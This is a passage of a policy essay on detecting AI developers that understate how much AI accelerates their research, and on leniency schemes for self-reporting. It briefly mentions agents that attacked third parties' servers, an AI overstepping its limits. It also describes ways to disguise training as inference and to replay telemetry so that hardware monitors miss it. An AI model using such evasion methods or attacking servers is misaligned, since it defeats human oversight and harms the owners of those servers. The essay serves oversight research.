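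The delay is short, and sometimes negative, because cleared land and permits reveal a site long before it opens. But photographs don't show what the chips are doing. If one developer gives research agents 10% of its computing power and another gives them 60%, their data centres look the same from above. Epoch AI also often can't tell which company uses a site, because developers' rental deals with firms such as Oracle and Amazon are usually secret.

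Cloud providers could fill part of this gap. A provider bills for chip time, so it knows almost immediately and almost exactly how many chips a developer rented and when. If a developer reported using a million chip-hours in a month and its providers had billed for 1.5 million, an overseer would know that a third of the usage was missing from the report. But the bills wouldn't show whether a job was research or customer service, and no outside provider bills Google for the chips it owns. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and invest in it, so they have little reason to volunteer anything. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models, but the rule would not have covered American developers.

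A regulator could buy a subscription to what may be the best private data on data centres, a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that SemiAnalysis sells the model to companies and doesn't publish it.

### Hiring

Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups start by estimating how many researchers a developer employs, because public sources make this feasible. Headcount matters mainly because hiring could also explain faster progress. If a developer's models improve twice as fast while its research staff grows by a fifth, hiring probably doesn't explain most of the change.

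Job advertisements appear before people start work, but people may not update their professional profiles until months afterward. Job titles are also vague, since "member of technical staff" may describe someone who designs training methods or someone who maintains servers.

Hiring is almost useless as a direct sign of automation because automation could either raise or lower it. A developer whose agents write the code may need fewer engineers, or it may want more because each one now gets more done. It may also stop hiring because it is short of money.

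### Released models and the trend

Anyone with an account can test a publicly available model and compare it with its predecessors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, close to the 1.9x that METR later found in Anthropic's scores. But the speedup Epoch AI found coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can therefore nearly double the measured rate of progress, whether or not AI did any of the research behind it.

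Outsiders also had difficulty explaining the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's performance. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists several possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. AI may have learned general skills that help on many tests at once. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much faster, which Todd doubts.

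OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 could also have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so one model showed the gains from two years of ordinary human research. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks anyone who credits AI for the improvement has to rule it out first.

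Even the data METR obtained from inside Anthropic is consistent with more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's published graph and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the points quite well.

A developer can also choose which models outsiders can test, and so how long this kind of evidence is delayed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after it announced Mythos Preview, and by its own calculation Opus 4.7 was within the margin of error of the old trend. If it had never mentioned Mythos, outsiders testing its newest public model would have seen no acceleration. The chart Kaplan published on 4 December included three internal models, from August, September and November, that customers still couldn't use, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above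 Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on sale.

### Results from models nobody can use

A published result sometimes reveals an unreleased model. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, after about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. gw guesses that the solver was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. If so, outsiders saw what the model could do about ten weeks before they could use it.

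The proof is excellent evidence of ability because anyone can check it, but it is much weaker evidence of research speed. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, whereas much of AI research consists of choosing what to try next. OpenAI also decided when to publish the proof, and a company trying to look slow could have withheld it.

Counting discoveries across a whole field makes the evidence less dependent on what any one company chooses to disclose. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries. By August, discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, and mathematical results, which are harder to count, had accelerated somewhat. Optimisations, meaning improvements to algorithms, are the closest of the three to AI research and showed no dramatic change. That may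 not be reassuring, because AI developers have the strongest commercial reasons to keep their own optimisations secret, and Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that the labs have made discoveries they haven't disclosed.

### Better algorithms leave no buildings

Outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power but not its algorithms, and even their estimates of how much computation individual models took to train have been poor. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported Kaplan's 4 December disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

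backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Replying there, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, recalled having put the original training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Nesov now thinks it may have needed about half as many chips. Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

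An error of this size can hide a large acceleration. Suppose a developer's new model is as good as last year's methods would have made it with 12 times the computing power. An outsider who believes that training used four times as much computing power concludes that algorithms became three times as efficient, an ordinary year. If the developer in fact used only a third more, algorithms became nine times as efficient:

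$$\frac{12}{4} = 3 \qquad \frac{12}{4/3} = 9 = 3^2$$

An estimate of a developer's computing power that is wrong by a factor of three can hide a doubling in the speed of algorithmic progress, so that two ordinary years of progress happen in one.

Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving across the industry vary much more than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found a range of about 1.1x to 300x a year, mainly because good data are scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, gives about 6x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16x to 60x for the yearly fall in the least compute needed to match an existing capability. MIRI relied on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. If those were too high by the same factor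 every year, the growth rate would still be right, but if the overestimate has grown, efficiency has improved even faster than MIRI calculated.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that rules should consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as training compute. AI now does more of the work on algorithms, he said, so progress may keep speeding up without much larger training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said Anthropic had recommended since June lowering the legal threshold to $10^{25}$ operations. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also acknowledged that disclosing its training compute put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, which is why other labs keep their figures secret.

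### Reading the chips

Some researchers want to check computing use without relying on the developer's records. A chip's power draw changes with the work it does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an inspector could tell training from inference with a current sensor clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a common AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 open models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

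Training stood out mainly because it includes a step that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the chip draws power differently during it.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested a detector on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed real inference with brief updates to a small add-on to the model, and the detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for a short, deep dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

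Inspectors wouldn't need a sensor on every chip. If a developer ran hidden training on 5% of its chips and inspectors tested 100 at random with a 98% detection rate, the chance of missing it entirely would be under 1%. At 97% accuracy, some chips not running hidden training would also be wrongly flagged, so inspectors would have to repeat suspicious readings.

A cheaper method uses the chips' built-in sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on more than 100 hours of sensor readings, including 59 disguised training jobs. Its detection rate fell to about 43% on the hardest disguise. The larger weakness is that the operator's own software reports the readings, so a developer could replay ones recorded during innocent work. The clamp avoids this problem, but inspectors need physical access and probably a permanent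 presence. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip and models far smaller than frontier ones.

Distinguishing training from inference does not show whether AI is speeding up a developer's research. Even a perfect sensor would give the same label to an agent designing the next model and a chatbot answering a customer, because both are running inference. It could catch a developer that secretly trained a large model during an agreed pause, but not one whose agents had taken over the research. The distinction may also become unreliable as the two kinds of work converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). To detect acceleration, inspectors would have to see what the agents were asked to do, which means reading the developer's data.

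Developers also have a serious security objection to sensors. Researchers have used similar physical signals to recover models' designs and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A spy could therefore use an inspector's clamp to steal the same information. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they kept only one measurement in 256, so inspectors could use coarser sensors, which should leak less. Cloud customers would still want proof that nobody was reconstructing their conversations.

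Verification also gets harder as training takes less computing power. Some proposed international agreements would monitor only large clusters, and backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need, and that a model as strong as Fable might still take about $10^{26}$ operations to train, even with this year's better methods.

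### Could anyone spot a 4x developer?

Before Mythos, Anthropic's score on its capability index was rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. A gap of that size is a reasonable minimum for suspicion, since one unusually large model might produce it. A developer that sped up its research 4x but told its regulator 1.5x would see its scores rise by 54 points a year, rather than the 20 its claim implies. If it sold every model it built, the gap would reach 5.8 points in about two months. For a developer with a 2.2x speedup that claims 1.8x, it would take 13 months.

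Outsiders could catch a developer that sells its best models if it lied and grossly understated its speedup, but they could not catch the small understatement that matters near a 2x threshold. They would still have to show that AI caused the speedup, or persuade someone with legal powers to find out. Outside evidence is probably most useful for persuading such a person, because it could give an attorney general grounds for a subpoena.

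Suppose a suspicious trend leads to an investigation of 30% of developers that claim 1.5x at 4x, and half of those investigations find the truth. If the detection probability $p$ from all other sources is 20%, it rises to

$$1 - 0.8 \times (1 - 0.15) = 32\%$$

The penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain then falls from $500 million to about $310 million. These inputs are guesses. For the developer at 2.2x, $p$ would hardly change.

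The developer at 4x could avoid suspicion by selling only models that fit the old trend, but it would lose sales. At $40 billion in annual revenue, a 1% loss would be $400 million, four times what it gained by hiding the speedup. Watching releases can therefore deter concealment even if nobody proves it. But a developer that had already decided to keep its strongest models for its own research would lose no additional sales.

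## Leniency and safe harbor for developers that report themselves

Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer understated how much AI speeds up its research, but the developer has the proof. An overseer can try to get it by offering leniency, which means reducing or waiving the penalty for a company that reports its own breach before anyone else finds it. Regulators already do this with price-fixing, pollution and aviation errors. A safe harbor is a promise written into law not to penalise certain conduct or disclosures, or use them against the discloser.

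### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard argument for leniency. Suppose the penalty for an offence is $500 million and the chance of detection is one in five, so an offender expects to lose $100 million. If the regulator charges anyone who confesses $99 million, the offender does slightly better by confessing. A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose about as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence. The regulator saves the cost of finding the companies that confess, and those companies pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full penalty.

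Leniency for self-reporting works well for an offender who keeps the gain after confessing, such as a factory that dumped its waste last year and has already saved the disposal cost. A developer that hides how much AI speeds up its research gains only while the secret lasts, so if it confesses, it loses the rest of the gain and also faces the penalty.

As before, silence is worth $G - pF$ on average: the gain minus the detection probability times the full penalty. Let $s$ be the reduced penalty for a developer that confesses at the outset and so gives up all of $G$. It confesses only if

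$$-s \ge G - pF, \quad\text{so}\quad s \le pF - G$$

Since $s$ can't be negative unless the overseer pays the developer, even a full amnesty works only if $pF$ is at least $G$. But then the developer had no reason to conceal anything in the first place.

Full amnesty from SB 53's $1 million fine is worth $0.2 million to a developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught, which is too little to persuade one that would give up $100 million by accepting it. Generous leniency can't make up for a small penalty, because amnesty is worth no more than the penalty it removes.

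### When a developer would still confess

A developer's incentive to confess changes after it has begun hiding the speedup. It may have replaced the model that produced the speedup, so that it has little left to gain from hiding it, or it may learn that evaluators are about to open the relevant logs. The table shows the largest penalty a developer would accept to confess in each case.

| Situation | Gain still to come | Detection probability | With a $1 million penalty | With a $500 million penalty |
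|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment has just begun | $100 million | 20% | Won't confess | Nothing |
| The model is nearly obsolete | $10 million | 20% | Won't confess | $90 million |
| Evaluators have asked for the logs | $100 million | 90% | Won't confess | $350 million |

An overseer could easily set the price of confessing too low. A developer that hides its speedup until it has collected $90 million of the $100 million, then confesses for free, keeps the $90 million. The price therefore has to be at least $90 million, which is also the most the developer would pay when its model is nearly obsolete. With a penalty of $600 million, the developer would pay up to $110 million, so the overseer could set the price anywhere from $90 million to $110 million.

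Keeping a developer's report confidential can also reduce what it loses by reporting itself. Suppose $60 million of its gain comes from keeping rivals uninformed and $40 million from avoiding a compulsory wait. A public report would cost the developer all $100 million, but a confidential one would cost only $40 million. If the chance of detection is one in five, a full amnesty would then induce a report when the penalty for being caught is $200 million, instead of $500 million. Rivals might still guess the truth if the developer suddenly stopped using its best model.

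Leniency is easiest to justify when the company's leaders never chose to conceal anything. For example, an internal auditor might discover in May that a research manager left a 2.6x estimate out of the March report. The leaders must then either correct the report or join the concealment, and a heavy penalty for the original omission would push them towards silence.

### Polluters confess to paperwork

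In the 1990s the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The company reported this to the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for a problem officials would probably never have discovered. Cases like this led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to adopt its Audit Policy in 1995.

Under the policy, a company avoids the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through regular audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 days. It still owes whatever it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

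Companies used the offer mostly for small matters. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those in the agency's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of the others. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for self-reported violations, $17,800 in the agency's own administrative cases and about $527,000 in the cases it took to federal court.

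The discount probably explains some of this. If the punitive part makes up a share $x$ of the fine and the chance of detection is $p$, confessing lowers the expected fine only if $x$ is greater than $1-p$. The telephone company GTE failed to tell local authorities about batteries full of sulphuric acid. The punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million and its savings were only $52,264, so confessing lowered its expected fine if it put the chance of detection above about 2%. A developer with a $100 million gain and a $1 million punitive fine would have to put that chance above 99%. Pfaff and colleagues couldn't test this explanation properly, because the agency's data rarely split the fine into its two parts.

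They also suspect that some companies confess to trivial violations to distract the agency from serious ones. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) models a similar danger in price-fixing, where firms may set up "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable products and confess to those to protect the valuable ones. An AI developer could likewise admit to filing a report three days late and gain a reputation for candour that makes a misleading figure in the same report less likely to be questioned.

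The agency's refusal to forgive the savings may discourage serious offenders from reporting themselves, but it guards against companies that break the rules while planning to confess. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a factory that knows inspectors come every December. If confession wiped out the whole fine, the factory could turn off its smokestack filter every January and claim to discover the fault every November. A developer subject to a 60-day wait could likewise break the rule and then confess with each new model.

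*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators also moved their enforcement effort away from these companies. The 2008 version of the study found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with worse records. An AI regulator would therefore be unwise to reward every disclosure with fewer inspections. If it halved its inspections of a developer and the chance of detection fell from 20% to 10%, the penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain would double to $1 billion.

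### Pilots have less to lose

Aviation's confidential reporting works on a much larger scale. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent it well over 1.5 million reports of errors and near misses. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned, and the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it.

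A pilot who reports an error within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in some other way, although the violation stays on record. This protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

Pilots gain nothing by straying from their assigned altitude and lose little by admitting it, so a modest promise of leniency is enough to get them to report. The number of reports shows that people trust the aviation reporting system, but nobody knows how many errors go unreported. For AI developers, the system is a better model for reporting laboratory accidents than for reporting research acceleration, because developers want more acceleration.

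The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which failed badly in 2007. Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the planes, which made more than 1,400 further flights before the checks were complete. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress. The FAA then proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

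### Why cartels race to confess

The strongest evidence for leniency comes from cartels, which are secret agreements between rivals to fix prices or share out markets. Many cartel members confess, although the theory above suggests that few should, given how much they gain by staying silent.

In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity to the first cartel member that confessed before an investigation began, and made immunity possible even after one had begun. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Miller (2009) studied every cartel case the department brought over 20 years in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*. The results are consistent with leniency exposing existing cartels and deterring new ones. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred the deterrence from how the number of discoveries rose and fell.

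The certainty of leniency seems to matter as well as its generosity. Zhou's (2016) *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* examined the European Commission's cartel cases from 1996 to 2014. Under the Commission's original programme, a member had confessed before the investigation began in only 24% of detected cartels. In February 2002, the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first company that came forward with evidence before an investigation, and the share then nearly tripled.

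Even so, 54% of the 338 applications in Zhou's data came after an investigation had started. Marx and colleagues estimate the share at 80–90% in the United States. These companies were helping the authorities finish a case more than volunteering a secret. Applications also follow investigations of other cartels. Among European cartels with overlapping members, 44% of applications came within six months of a raid on a different cartel involving one of the same firms. A developer under subpoena for failing to report security incidents might similarly decide to correct its acceleration figures before investigators reach them.

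*Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* separates two reasons for a cartel member to confess. The prosecution effect is the fear that the authorities will win a conviction anyway, and the pre-emption effect is the fear that another member will confess first. In a laboratory experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, found that a high fine combined with immunity for the first to confess strongly deterred collusion even when the chance of outside detection was zero, mostly because players feared that others would confess.

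A developer that hides its own acceleration has no co-conspirator who might confess first, so leniency can motivate it only through the prosecution effect, the fear that the regulator will catch it. That fear depends on the same small probability of detection, $p$, that made concealment attractive. Copying cartel leniency into AI law would therefore do little by itself.

Leniency can also weaken the threat of detection that makes it work. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, reports that leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. One possible reason is that authorities came to rely on confessions and investigated less on their own. In European Commission cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, all but two investigations began with a company seeking immunity. The fall could also mean that there are fewer cartels, though Lapenta thinks this explanation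 is too optimistic.

### Giving the developer someone to fear

A developer that hides how much AI speeds up its research has no co-conspirator, but some people know what it did. If the law granted leniency to the first of them to come forward, the developer would have to worry that one of them might.

If an amnesty raised each employee's chance of reporting the true figure from 1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 employees would report it would rise from 18% to 64%. The penalty needed to deter a developer from hiding the figure for a $100 million gain would fall from about $550 million to $156 million. With a $500 million penalty, the developer would pay up to about $220 million to confess before its staff did, even if confessing meant giving up the whole gain.

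Amnesty appeals most to those who took part, such as the manager who chose the low estimate or the officer who signed the report. Two officers might each stand to gain $1 million from a false report and face a personal penalty of $5 million if caught. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 million, so they break even by staying silent. If one officer thinks there is also a 10% chance that the other will confess first, the chance of punishment rises to 28% and the expected penalty to $1.4 million. That officer would then do better to confess in return for amnesty and give up the $1 million.

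An amnesty for individuals works only if they face a penalty. SB 53 fines developers, not their staff, so an amnesty from its fines wouldn't help a research manager. Lawmakers would first have to make officers personally liable for what they certify. The amnesty also wouldn't protect anyone's job or unvested shares, which worry most employees more than a fine does.

Corporate leniency often also protects the employees involved, so an employee can wait for the company to report. To keep both under pressure to report first, the law could refuse the company leniency if an employee or contractor had already reported. It should also deny leniency to whoever ordered the false report. Otherwise, an executive could plan the concealment and then escape punishment by being the first to confess.

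Contractors and cloud providers could also compete to report first if they had duties of their own. For example, the law could require both the developer and its cloud provider to report how many hours of chip time the developer used, and penalise each for a false figure. If they agreed to understate it, each would have to trust the other not to confess, as cartel members do. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, might still prefer to protect its lead.

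### Terms for an AI amnesty

Leniency should cover only a developer's failure to report how much AI speeds up its research. Fast research isn't an offence, so it needs no leniency, and any safeguards or waiting period triggered by a high speedup should still apply in full once the developer reports it.

As with stop orders, the overseer can set the penalty for a developer that confesses in days of lost use instead of dollars. Suppose a developer hides a new model's speedup to avoid a 60-day wait. If it confesses, it must stop using the model for 60 days from the date of the confession. It then gets about as many days of use as an honest developer, though it had some of them earlier. If the overseer catches it instead, the order lasts 360 days. At a one-in-five chance of detection, a developer that stays silent loses an average of 72 days, which is more than the 60 it would lose by confessing.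 Raising the penalty for confessing to 65 days would remove the advantage of having had the model early and still leave a reason to confess.

The table compares possible terms with those of the older programmes.

| | Polluters | Pilots | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator forgives | Punitive part of the fine | Fine or suspension | Penalty for a late, incomplete or mistaken report |
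| What the reporter still owes | Savings from the violation, and repairs | Nothing | Corrected figures, original records, and the full wait |
| Deadline | 21 days after discovery | 10 days | 14 days after discovery |
| Exclusions | Repeat violations, serious harm | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, a violation in the past five years | Deliberate falsehoods, repeat cases, matters already under investigation |

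A short deadline matters more for AI than for pollution, because 21 days is a third of a 60-day wait. The deadline should start on the day anyone responsible for the report learns of the mistake. If it started when the board learned, managers would have a reason not to tell the board.

The hardest choice is whether leniency should cover deliberate falsehoods. Cartel authorities forgive deliberate crimes because they need the evidence, but aviation regulators don't forgive deliberate violations. A sensible compromise would deny leniency to a company that knowingly lied but offer it to subordinates who helped, since they are the people most likely to expose the lie. The overseer would also need a factual test for "deliberate", such as whether the people who approved the report had seen the estimate it left out. That is easier to establish than whether they believed the figure they published.

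The exclusion for repeat cases should treat a group of related companies as one, so that a developer can't regain eligibility by setting up a new subsidiary. But a company that buys a smaller laboratory and finds false reports in the laboratory's files should have a separate route to leniency. The EPA already offers special terms to new owners who want a clean start at facilities they have just acquired.

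A developer that never measured its acceleration would have no missing figure to confess, so leniency can't replace a duty to measure.

### Confidentiality and lawsuits

A developer that confesses to one government may give others evidence against it. Leniency from California wouldn't bind New York, the European Commission or the Securities and Exchange Commission, and shareholders could quote the confession in a lawsuit. Lapenta examines private damages claims and uncoordinated national programmes among the possible reasons for the decline in cartel leniency.

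Two American laws partly protect companies that report to the government from the lawsuits that can follow. A cartel member that wins leniency and cooperates with victims pays only for the damage it caused, instead of the usual triple damages. A 2022 federal law keeps companies' mandatory cyberattack reports out of evidence in court, but plaintiffs can still prove the same facts from other records. The second rule would also suit AI developers. A shareholder could still obtain the 2.6x estimate from the company's files, but couldn't use the company's report as proof.

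As a further safeguard, aviation reports go to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone. California already divides these roles between the Office of Emergency Services, which collects developers' reports, and the attorney general, who sues. A law could stop the office from passing a self-report to the attorney general unless one of the exclusions applied.

If the office kept self-reports completely secret, the public would go on relying on figures that the state knows to be false. The office could require the developer to correct any false figure it had published, and could publish the reasons and the underlying estimates a year later, when they would be less useful to rivals. A correction would alert competitors to the speedup and so make developers less willing to confess, but an overseer that let a false figure stand would be helping to conceal the truth.

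### When a safe harbor becomes a shield

Most safe harbors for AI so far protect companies from liability for harm. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through testing or internal review, if it substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published technical information about their models. California's SB 813, from the same year, proposed legal protection for developers certified by a private body.

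Critics object that such laws let a company avoid liability to its victims by filing paperwork. The objection is strong when disclosure earns immunity for whatever the product later does, but much weaker when it only reduces the penalty for disclosing late. If OpenAI kept incidents from the public, as California alleges, a narrow amnesty could have excused it for correcting the number late, but wouldn't have protected it from claims by Hugging Face or anyone else whose servers its agents attacked.

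In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI models in good faith, so that developers couldn't sue them or close their accounts. It would cover only the researchers, so developers couldn't use it to protect themselves.

Even a narrow amnesty can protect a dishonest developer if the regulator stops looking once it has a confession, as the FAA's supervisor did at Southwest. The agency should therefore check self-reports. Officials who didn't negotiate the deal could examine a random third of them, including the logs behind them, and cancel the leniency if the developer had left out an estimate it knew about. A developer that admitted to a 2.1x speedup to hide a 3x one would then risk the penalty for both the original false report and the false self-report.
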